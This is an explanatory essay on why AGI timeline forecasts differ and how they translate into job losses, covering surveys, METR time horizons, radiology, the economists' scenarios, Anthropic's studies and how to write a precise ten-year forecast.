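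Forecasting sites have a different selection problem because their participants select themselves, and people who follow AI closely are more likely to join. Sarma and colleagues found in April 2026 that prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly put AGI in the 2030s, earlier than surveys of researchers did.

Money may influence answers too. The heads of leading AI companies expect much more progress than LEAP's median expert does, and an early date for AGI helps them raise money. They have also seen models that outsiders haven't, so an early date could reflect either their financial interest or their knowledge of those models. Sceptics can have interests as well, since a professor whose approach competes with language models would gain if those models stalled.

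Money doesn't explain every early date, though. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to lose shares worth $2 million when he left OpenAI in 2024 rather than accept a clause barring him from criticising the company. In July 2026, he and his colleagues still wrote that AI companies would probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years.

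### Do today's methods suffice?

Even researchers who answer the same question disagree widely. Among those asked in 2023 to name the year when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, the earliest 15% of answers were 2030 or sooner and the latest 15% were 2073 or later. Few researchers seem to realise how far apart they are. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, only 10% said "a lot".

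Much of this disagreement is about whether today's kind of AI can reach AGI. Scott Alexander thinks it probably can. In his view, AI is already clever enough for most knowledge work, since it can answer quantum physics questions that take more intelligence than most office jobs. It can't do those jobs yet because it gets confused, makes things up, doesn't understand its situation and isn't good at acting on its own. He takes METR's results as a sign that AI is overcoming these weaknesses at an exponential rate.

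The news site Cybernews recently surveyed 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said current methods are enough, and 26% said they might be. Gary Marcus, probably the best-known critic of current methods, has argued for many years that neural networks become unreliable when a case differs too much from their training examples.

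Alexander takes this possibility seriously and gives two reasons why progress might stall. Models learn largely from human work, and top-level work is much scarcer than average work, so the last improvements could be the hardest. Many jobs also require people to keep learning, for example from last month's mistakes, but a language model normally stays the same after training and has to rely on notes, which may not be a good enough substitute. Partly for reasons like these, he leaves a 25% chance that AI still won't be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2045.

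People who think AGI needs a breakthrough may still expect it soon. In the Cybernews survey, 22% of researchers said that AGI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years. At least 18% of all respondents must have given one of these two answers and also said that AGI needs a breakthrough. If a breakthrough is needed, the date depends on when somebody has the right idea, and there is no trend to extend to predict that.

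The survey is small, and its definition of AGI is fairly easy to meet. It covers any system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Even so, nearly a quarter of these researchers thought such a system already existed, while 4% thought one never would. So some of their disagreement must be about what existing AI can do.

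### Will AI research speed itself up?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect early dates largely because they think AI will take over AI research and speed it up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that decades of progress could then happen in years, but gives reasons for doubt. Researchers work with vague goals and often need a long time to find out whether a new algorithm has improved a model, and making AI better at writing code doesn't remove either problem.

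AI could soon supply so much research talent that there isn't nearly enough computing power for its experiments, and nobody has observed progress under those conditions. Alexander thinks the acceleration in research could stall for lack of computing power or become extremely fast, and he calls this uncertainty one of the biggest gaps in his thinking.

The report cites a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% for experts in AI forecasting and 8% for superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI already did better than human researchers on month-long projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts started above it. If so, the two groups nearly agree about what such AI would do and disagree mainly about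 whether it will exist soon.

Fitting six years of progress into two would triple the pace and greatly change any AGI date. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is 30 years away at today's pace. If progress becomes three times as fast after two years, the remaining 28 years of work take just over nine, and AGI arrives in about 11 years. Two people can therefore agree about how much work remains and still give dates 19 years apart if only one of them expects the speed-up. METR's report on Anthropic showed that even people with access to a company's internal evidence find it hard to tell how much of a speed-up comes from AI.

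### What does reliability cost?

LEAP's answers suggest that experts expect a long wait between impressive AI and AGI. The median expert saw an even chance that, by 2030, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The same panel's median for AGI was 2050. One possible reason for the 20-year gap is that AI would still need to become more reliable.

We can roughly estimate how much longer it would take to meet the 99% standard that Marcus has suggested from METR's first results for Claude Opus 4.5. If the logistic curve through the model's 50% and 80% horizons also holds at higher success rates, its 99% horizon was about seven seconds. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which is about 240 times longer, or about eight doublings.

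At one doubling every 131 days, AI would therefore take just under three years to go from completing eight-hour tasks 80% of the time to completing them 99% of the time. If reliability improved more slowly and the 99% horizon doubled only once a year, it would take eight years. METR's tests can't measure a 99% horizon, so both numbers are only illustrations.

AGI also has to work in fields where AI is weaker than in software. METR expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by factors of hundreds or thousands, and a factor of a thousand takes about ten more doublings. Adding both delays to LEAP's milestone in 2030 gives an AGI date of 2036 if horizons double every 131 days, or 2048 if they double once a year.

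LEAP's experts may not have reasoned this way, but the calculation shows how two people can accept the same forecast for 2030 and still date AGI 12 years apart, just because they disagree about how quickly AI becomes dependable and spreads to other kinds of work. Alexander expects the weaknesses that make AI undependable to shrink about as fast as METR's horizons grow. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work at OpenAI suggests the slower rate, at least for getting easier tasks right nearly every time.

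### Why the dates move in both directions

AGI dates have not always moved earlier. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey first published in short form in 2014, found a median of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, gave a date of 2061. The two surveys had different respondents and wording, so the later date doesn't show that anyone had become more pessimistic. For the same reason, the latest AI Impacts date of 2042, though similar to the 2014 result, doesn't mean that researchers have returned to their old view.

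Comparisons between AI Impacts' own rounds are safer because most of the questions stayed the same. The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed from 2016 to 2022, then became 13 years earlier over the next 14 months, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The 2023 round also surveyed authors from six publications instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two had very similar opinions to the full group.

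The researchers' forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than their overall forecast, which moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in both rounds, and on average those dates moved only one year earlier. Eleven of the 32 moved later. Many of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move earlier.

A distant date may also express a general impression more than a calculation, and a year of dramatic news can change an impression quickly. In 2023, for example, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but only 24 to do every task better than people. (The two dates don't strictly conflict if solving such a problem doesn't count as a task that human workers can do.)

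Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) moved earlier, while the date for a 10% chance moved later. They had become less confident that it would happen very soon, but also less likely to think it would take more than a century.

Individual forecasters have also changed direction. In 2025 Lifland moved his dates later, and in 2026 he moved them earlier. Each change can be reasonable, because a single result about how much AI helps researchers affects every later year of the forecast.

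People can also react to the same events in opposite ways. In 2025 and again in 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and farming at level 9. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89. But in the nine months between the surveys, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much.

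## Does a date for AGI tell us what will happen to jobs?

Even if every forecaster agreed that AGI would arrive in 2036, we couldn't work out from that date how many accountants or lorry drivers would have jobs in 2037. The date only tells us when machines will be able to do certain work. To get from there to a number of jobs, a forecaster has to answer six questions:

1. Which tasks can a machine do?
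2. For which of those tasks does it cost less than a person, including the cost of checking and correcting its work?
3. How much of that work do employers actually give to machines?
4. How do employers redesign the jobs? They can cut staff, or have people spend more time on the tasks that remain.
5. If the product gets cheaper, how much more of it do customers buy?
6. What new work appears, and do people or machines do it?

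Most definitions of AGI cover only what a machine can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition also caps the cost, but at five times that of the equivalent human labour. A system could therefore meet that definition and still cost employers more than hiring people. The AI Impacts question about full automation of labor (FAOL) requires machines to be cheaper than people, but respondents are told to ignore adoption.

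### A worked example

Imagine an industry in which machines could do 80% of the work, measured by the time people spend on it. Using a machine would be cheaper for half of that work, and employers have automated 40% of the part where it pays. The share of labour time they save is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16

Work that used to take people 100 hours now takes them 84, so each hour of labour produces *A* = 1/0.84 ≈ 1.19 times as much as before.

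If customers get the whole benefit, the price falls by 16%. How much more they buy depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Sales grow by a factor of *A*^*e*, and each unit sold needs only 1/*A* as much labour. Employment therefore changes by a factor of

*A*^(*e* − 1)

Employment falls by about 8% if *e* = 0.5 and rises by about 9% if *e* = 1.5. The technology and its adoption are the same in both cases, which differ only in how strongly customers respond to price changes.

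The next table shows what happens when machines can do every task, and then when they also become cheaper and more widely used.

| Work machines can do | Share of that where they are cheaper | Share of that which employers automate | Labour time saved | Employment if *e* = 0.5 | Employment if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 16% | −8% | +9% |
| 100% | 50% | 40% | 20% | −11% | +12% |
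| 100% | 90% | 40% | 36% | −20% | +25% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 81% | −56% | +129% |

Making every task feasible for AI changes employment by only about three more percentage points. Lower costs and wider adoption change it far more, and a date for AGI doesn't account for either.

The formula assumes that labour is the industry's only cost, that the AI is free, and that competition forces firms to pass on everything they save. It also assumes that wages and working hours stay the same and that only the price affects demand. These are strong assumptions, and relaxing just one can reverse the answer. If labour makes up only half of the industry's costs, a 16% saving on labour cuts the price by 8%, and employment falls by about 5% at *e* = 1.5 instead of rising by 9%. Employment would then grow only if *e* were above about 2.1.

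The example also covers only one industry. Customers who pay less for its product can spend the difference on other things, which creates work elsewhere. An industry can therefore lose 8% of its jobs without total employment falling nearly as much.

The formula no longer works if machines can also do the extra work created by higher demand. Suppose employers save 99% of the labour time per unit and *e* is 1.5. Sales grow a thousandfold, and the remaining 1% of the work needs ten times as many people as the whole industry used to employ. But if employers save 100%, the industry needs nobody, however much it sells. Anyone who expects growing demand to protect jobs is therefore assuming that people will keep some part of the work.

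### Why radiologists still have jobs

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton forecast that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Most accounts leave out his qualification, quoted in Inside Story, that "It might be ten years". The forecast went wrong in the step from what AI could do to what would happen to radiologists' jobs.

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton make the forecast, separates the prediction from the advice to stop training radiologists. As a claim about reading images, the prediction has held up fairly well. Radiologists now work with software that matches or exceeds their performance, according to Knowable Magazine. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton said in 2025 he had been speaking only about image analysis.

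The advice was bad. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Estimates vary by source, and the figures that AI Forecast Ledger used show growth of 17% between 2014 and 2023. One recruiting site listed 7,469 openings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. The Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, had expanded its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

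The answers to several of the six questions help explain this. Reading scans is only part of the job, and radiologists who spend less time on it can spend more time consulting other doctors, monitoring patients or performing procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Demand also grew, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made imaging cheaper and faster.

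Radiology doesn't prove that cheaper products always save jobs, though. Demand for scans would have risen even without AI, because the population was getting older and more people had health insurance. We can't tell how many of today's radiologists have jobs because of lower prices.

If American hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and taken no radiology trainees for five years, they would now be short of another 6,000 radiologists, or a sixth of the profession. This estimate assumes they would otherwise have trained about 1,200 a year. They offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology this year and filled 97.6% of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), a company blog post.

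Herpfer thinks most jobs will be reasonably safe in the medium run for similar reasons, but he makes an exception for AGI. A job survives partial automation because some of its tasks still need a person, and a machine that could do all of the tasks would remove that protection.

### Is it 47% or 9%?

Two famous estimates of how many jobs machines could do differ by a factor of five. In *The Future of Employment*, first circulated in 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9%, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries.

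The two studies asked similar questions, but Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations, while Arntz and her colleagues scored individual workers' jobs. Frey and Osborne had machine-learning researchers judge whether machines could do all the tasks of 70 occupations. An algorithm then extended these judgements to 702 occupations, using the skills each one needs, such as originality, persuasion and dexterity. Arntz and her colleagues started from a survey in which workers described what they did at work, so two people with the same job title could get different scores.

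Both studies counted a job as high-risk if its score was above 70%, so their results depend heavily on whether they scored occupations or individual workers. If 30 of 100 bookkeepers only enter figures and score 89%, and the other 70 also advise clients and score 69%, the average is 75%. A study of occupations would then count all 100 jobs as high-risk, while a study of individual workers would count only 30, even if both used the same assumptions about what machines can do.

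Neither figure is a forecast of jobs lost by a certain date. Frey and Osborne suggested that the jobs could become automatable over "perhaps" a decade or two, and said they did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. Both studies address only the 80% in the worked example above. They also predate modern language models, so their judgements about which skills would be hard to automate are out of date.

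### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked about capability and employment separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

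Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the *slow* scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the *moderate* scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories can make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
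- In the *rapid* scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does better than every freelance programmer, paralegal, clerical worker and customer service agent, and it can compress years of research into months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could match humans on cost and reliability. The scenarios therefore cover the first two of the six questions, and the forecasters had to judge the rest themselves.

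The main measure of employment was the *labour force participation rate*, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. In the United States it was 62.6% in January 2025. These are the economists' answers, with medians for everything except the probabilities:

| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Participation in 2030 | Participation in 2050 | Unemployment in 2030 | Unemployment in 2050 |
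|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 5% | 5% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | between slow and rapid | between slow and rapid | 5% | 6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 59.3% | 55.0% | 6% | 6% |
| Overall forecast | | 61.0% | 58.3% | 5% | 5% |

Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, at no greater cost, the median economist expects labour force participation to be only about three percentage points lower that year than in 2025. The drop by 2050 is much larger, but some of it comes from an ageing population. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point gap between the rapid and slow scenarios to AI. In a population of 270 million, that is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million.

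Unemployment hardly changes in these forecasts because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. A journalist who followed only the unemployment rate would miss most of the job losses the economists expect.

The other groups mostly gave similar answers. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance and expected participation of 54.6% in 2050 if it happened. AI experts expected higher unemployment in that case, at 8%.

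### How quickly employers might adopt AI

The economists' forecasts of adoption help explain why they expect such a small effect by 2030. According to an estimate in the survey, generative AI assisted with 3.35% of American work hours in 2024. The median economist expects 10.1% in 2030 and 40% in 2050. Even in the rapid scenario, the figure for 2030 is only 24.2%, rising to 62% in 2050. The share of time saved would be smaller than the share of hours assisted. If AI cut the time for assisted work by a quarter, assisting 24.2% of hours would save about 6% of labour time.

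In their written explanations, economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect measured productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but its length is a guess. AI companies earned about twice as much revenue in 2025 as forecasters expected at the start of the year, so customers have started paying for AI faster than predicted. Some recent models can also complete tasks that take a person a working week, so the 38.6% chance of slow progress now looks too high.

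The economists were very unsure about labor force participation under the rapid scenario. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, gives their 80% range for 2050 as 45.5% to 61%. When Karger and colleagues combined everyone's full distributions, they found a 14.3% chance of participation below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

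The paper also estimates how much it would help to know which scenario will happen. For economic growth in 2030, differences between the scenarios account for only 5.1% of the variance in the economists' forecasts. The rest is uncertainty and disagreement about what the economy will do within each scenario. The figure is low partly because the economists gave rapid progress a small chance. But by a rough calculation from the paper's numbers, it would still be below 10% if they had given rapid progress a 50% chance.

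These results come from a small group of 69 economists, only two of whom were from the sample of well-known names. Participants were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and region, but this can't correct for a mistake that most economists share, such as treating AI that can do most human work as another personal computer.

The economists also disagree with the usual warnings about which jobs are at risk. They expect employment to shrink most among clerks, machine operators and assemblers. Even in the rapid scenario, their median forecast keeps business and analytical jobs at 20% to 21% of the labour force until 2050. Skilled trades and industrial work fall to 8% in 2050 in that scenario, from 12.5% in the overall forecast for 2030. Superforecasters and AI experts expect office work to shrink in the rapid scenario, to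 16% and 18% respectively. The economists' forecasts for individual occupations were unrelated to a standard measure of each one's exposure to language models.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted much faster change. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Fortune (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Sugarcoating the Risk'* reports that he called AI a "general labour substitute" in January 2026 and was arguing for a universal basic income by June. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that he has more recently said AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work.

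In an analysis published in July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no sign of such a shock so far. IBTimes UK reports that unemployment was 4.2% in June and there were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people. Unemployment had not risen faster in the occupations where people use Claude most to automate tasks. McCrory also found no occupation in which Claude handled every task, and he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

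The period in Amodei's warning runs until May 2030, so McCrory's data don't show that it was wrong, but they do show how much would have to change. An increase in unemployment from 4.2% to 10% would mean nearly ten million more unemployed people, based on Karger and colleagues' population figure. Amodei also said only that this "could" happen, so it is unclear what evidence would count against his warning.

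### What is happening to young workers

National employment figures could look healthy while a small group loses jobs, and Amodei and McCrory are both watching early-career workers. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Their August 2026 update found no widespread displacement but put the gap for young workers at 19%. If these workers made up 2% of the workforce, a 19% loss would remove about 0.4% of all jobs, which is easy to miss in national figures.

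Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found a similar decline among young workers, but one not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing young workers directly, we would expect larger losses at firms that use it. Something else may be reducing demand for the same occupations, though firms might also stop hiring because they expect to use AI soon.

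Wage data are ambiguous too. Employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but a 2026 study by Davis found that wages there have not fallen. Demand for these workers may still be strong, or wages may have held up because the lowest-paid people are missing from the average. If a team has two seniors on $100,000 and two juniors on $50,000, its average pay is $75,000. If one junior leaves and isn't replaced, the average rises to about $83,000 without anyone getting a raise.

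Anthropic has hired a sharply lower share of junior technical staff as its AI agents take on more work, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The company suggests that this may be an early sign of how hiring will change at other employers, but an AI company has better AI tools than most employers and is more enthusiastic about using them.

A gap in hiring can also do damage long before anyone loses a job. A firm that stops taking on juniors will have fewer experienced people to promote ten years later. The firm will have saved money if AI can do the senior work by then, but otherwise it will be short of experienced staff, as hospitals would have been short of radiologists if they had followed Hinton's advice.

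### What Anthropic's staff expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic study from October 2026, found that more than half of Anthropic's employees think AI could handle at least four-fifths of their present work by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. NDTV reports that the polls covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August, and that on average the staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work, compared with 28% for workers generally.

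Most staff also expected national unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most workers expected no more than about 8%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. Yet 95% of the staff expected Anthropic to employ more people within a year. These views are compatible if AI makes the staff's work more valuable and demand for it keeps growing, as in the cases above where *e* is 1.5. But the hiring forecast covers one booming company over one year, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast for the whole economy in 2030.

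McCrory says that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its staff may know something that other workers don't. But their jobs are unusually easy to automate, since many other people do physical work or serve customers in person, so the staff may be wrong about other jobs even if they are right about their own. The researchers calculated that the staff's answers imply economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, which is more than the 15% a year eventually reached in the extreme scenario of a separate Anthropic study.

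Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that the link is about equally strong. This suggests that the groups disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues, however, found that economists disagreed mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy. Both findings could be right, because economists have studied earlier technologies and differ over how well those examples apply to AI. Most other people probably have no detailed view of demand or adoption and assume that if AI takes over their work, others will lose their jobs too.

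### The same economy with different winners

In September 2026 Anthropic's researchers published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a model of how AI might affect the American economy by 2030. They stress that its three scenarios are not forecasts, according to Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?*. The growth figures below come from that article, and the figures for unemployment and workers' share of output come from The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs in four years* (2026).

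| Scenario | Economic output compared with no AI | Unemployment among knowledge workers | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | 4.5% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | 17.9% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, AI can do around half of all knowledge-work tasks, but adoption is incomplete and unemployment among knowledge workers is only 4.5%. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all of those tasks on its own, adoption is very fast and the economy creates few new knowledge-work tasks for people. The researchers think this scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

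In the extreme scenario, workers' share of output falls from about 60% today to 45.2%. Output reaches $44.4 trillion, so workers get about $20 trillion. A chart in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) shows that output would be $33.56 trillion without AI, and 60% of that is also about $20 trillion. The economy is almost a third larger than it would be without AI, but workers as a group earn about the same. Some workers, such as those in construction, would gain because faster design and permitting could increase building. Knowledge workers' wages would fall by more than 10%.

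A forecaster who counts only jobs would miss a fall in the share of output paid as wages. Even if everyone kept their job, that fall would matter a great deal to people who live on wages and own few investments.

### If machines can do the new work too

Some people who work on AI expect much greater job losses than the extreme scenario. In November 2026 Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, said it was very likely that "pretty much all humans on Earth will become permanently unemployable". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become*, he expects broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027 and permanent unemployment later. He thinks workers would first lose today's jobs, then move briefly into new ones, and finally find almost no work left. This is his personal view, not a company forecast.

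The argument should be taken seriously because it addresses a case where the worked example no longer applies. When tractors replaced farm workers, people could move to factories and offices because a tractor can't assemble a radio or keep accounts. If a machine can learn any job as quickly and cheaply as a person can, growing demand no longer helps workers. New industries will still appear, but their owners can use machines from the start.

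Competition from machines would also push down the wages of people who still had work, because an employer has little reason to pay a person much more than a machine costs. If a machine can do a year's work for $10,000, wages for that work will tend towards $10,000. If the cost falls tenfold, wages will tend towards $1,000, which is far too little to live on in a rich country. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes research finding that if AI can do virtually all knowledge tasks more cheaply than people, wages could collapse across many sectors, with severe unemployment and a dramatic fall in labour force participation.

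The standard economic reply is that people would still have a *comparative advantage* in some work. As long as computing power and robots are scarce, their owners will use them where they earn the most and leave other tasks to people, even if machines could do those tasks better. This is a good argument that some paid work would remain, but it doesn't show that the work would pay enough to live on, and it gets weaker as machines become more plentiful.

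People may also prefer a human for some jobs. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a computer "can't hold a patient's hand when they're crying". Laws such as the Medicare rule can protect jobs too, though governments can change them. These preferences and rules could support a lot of employment in a rich economy, as long as ordinary people have money to spend. If most income goes to the owners of machines, how much everyone else can spend will depend partly on taxes and benefits.

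This case depends on AI that surpasses people at all tasks. No such machine exists, so today's employment data can't confirm or refute it. Radiologists, accountants and programmers have all worked alongside software, but that software does only part of their job. The economists who considered the rapid scenario were asked about AI that surpasses people at most tasks, so their answers don't confirm this case either.

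### "All jobs" and "no jobs"

Even if AGI arrives by a particular year, much more would have to happen for AI to take all jobs by then. Suppose machines can do 95% of all work, are cheaper for 95% of that, and employers adopt them in 95% of those cases. People would still do about 14% of the original work. If demand for that work grew sevenfold, there would be as many jobs as before. For employment to fall close to zero, machines would have to do nearly all of the new work as well, including physical work and work that customers or the law reserve for people. There is no evidence that all of this will happen by 2036, even if AGI arrives well before then.

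The opposite claim, that AI will eliminate no jobs because new technology has always created enough new ones, generalizes from machines that could do only some of what people do. Even if total employment holds up, individual workers can lose out. A bookkeeper who loses a job at 55 won't necessarily become a nurse, even if hospitals are hiring. Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has already fallen behind, though the cause is disputed, and companies including Snap and Block have given AI as a reason for laying off thousands. Companies may prefer that explanation to admitting that they hired too many people, so their statements aren't proof. But anyone who says that no jobs will go has to explain away this evidence and assume that there will always be enough work that machines can't do more cheaply.

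## How can a ten-year forecast be stated without false precision?

Someone who says that AI will take all jobs by 2036 claims far more than they can know. Someone who says that AI could transform work in the coming years claims almost nothing, because no outcome would prove them wrong. A usable ten-year forecast avoids both faults by stating six things:

- an event, with a written test of whether it has happened
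- a range of dates or values, with the probability that the truth lies inside it
- the chance that the event doesn't happen within the period at all
- the conditions that the forecast assumes
- the date on which the forecaster made it
- the evidence that would change it, and by how much

### Eight events and "AGI 2027"

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine predictions. The last is Benaich's "AGI 2027", which is left undefined. The other eight describe events, such as a US state passing a law that requires businesses to accept cancellations from consumers' AI agents.

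A clear threshold makes even a failed prediction informative. The previous list predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents and that advertising spending on agents would reach $5 billion. The report found no evidence of either and recorded a miss, although the founder of one company had reported about $1 billion a year in transactions. Lee considers this the most useful prediction of its year, because the miss showed that shopping by AI agent exists but is still small. The report's 2018 prediction that deep learning would continue "to dominate the discussion" had no such threshold. A year later the report recorded a partial success but said it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

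Thresholds only help if the grader sticks to them. In 2021 the report predicted that a small model would match the best image-recognition score, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. It later counted the prediction as correct because a model scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. Forecasters who grade their own predictions should at least say in advance whether a near miss counts.

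Benaich's State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a strict hit rate of 48%. We can't tell whether that is good, because none of the listed predictions has a probability. The same hit rate would mean Benaich was almost perfectly calibrated if he gave each prediction a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if he gave each one 90%.

"AGI 2027" specifies neither a threshold for AGI nor a probability, so readers supply their own. *2025年人工智能现状报告* (Benaich, 2025), a copy of the previous year's edition, notes that AGI has no agreed definition and loosely describes it as machines that could match people. *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, an article about the new edition from Hong Kong's etnet, said the report predicted with extreme confidence that AGI would arrive in 2027, and described AGI as surpassing people's general intelligence.

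Lee argues that a forecaster who leaves the definition out may be more honest, because the choice of definition largely determines the date. But a forecaster who can't decide between a loose definition and a strict one could give a separate probability for each.

### Rewriting a bad sentence

Suppose a forecaster called Emil wrote "AGI arrives in 2033 and by 2036 all jobs are gone" and now wants to say what he really believes. (All the numbers in his example are invented for illustration.) He should first split the forecast in two, because the claim about jobs doesn't follow from the claim about AGI.

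The forecaster then has to define AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Two judges could still disagree about which tasks to test, so the paper adds a framework for measuring AGI.

A test can also be so narrow that passing it means little. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96%, but they think it gives policymakers very little information, since exam results don't even show whether AI can replace workers.

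Emil chooses the Forecasting Research Institute's strict conditions, which cover every mainly non-physical occupation. He names the institute's panel to decide by majority vote whether AI meets them. He also names a substitute, because an organisation can easily close within ten years.

Next he replaces the year with a distribution. When he wrote "2033", he meant that AGI was about as likely to arrive by then as not. He gives it a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033 and 60% by the end of 2036. That leaves a 40% chance that AGI won't arrive within his ten years, which the original sentence ruled out.

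Emil's 60% depends on what governments and companies do. He sees an 80% chance that nobody halts large training runs for a year or more. In that case he gives AGI a 70% chance by 2036, and if there is such a halt, he gives it 20%. His overall figure is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

Publishing the separate probabilities behind a forecast lets a reader who expects a halt substitute their own estimate. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because decision-makers want to know how their choices would change the outcome, and they can't learn that from a single probability such as 20% or 60%.

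Conditional forecasts can mislead about the effect of a halt, though. Governments are most likely to halt training when AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so worlds with a halt tend to be ones where AGI was already close. The gap between Emil's 70% and 20% therefore doesn't measure the halt's effect. To estimate that, he would have to compare two worlds that were alike until governments decided whether to halt training.

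Finally, he dates the forecast and says what would change his mind. Suppose he picks one test, whether AI can reliably finish software projects that take a person several weeks by the end of 2028. He thinks AI has an 80% chance of passing if AGI will arrive by 2036, and a 30% chance if it won't. He starts with a 60% chance of AGI by 2036, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If AI passes, he multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.3, which gives 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. If AI fails, he multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, which gives about 0.43 to 1, or a 30% chance.

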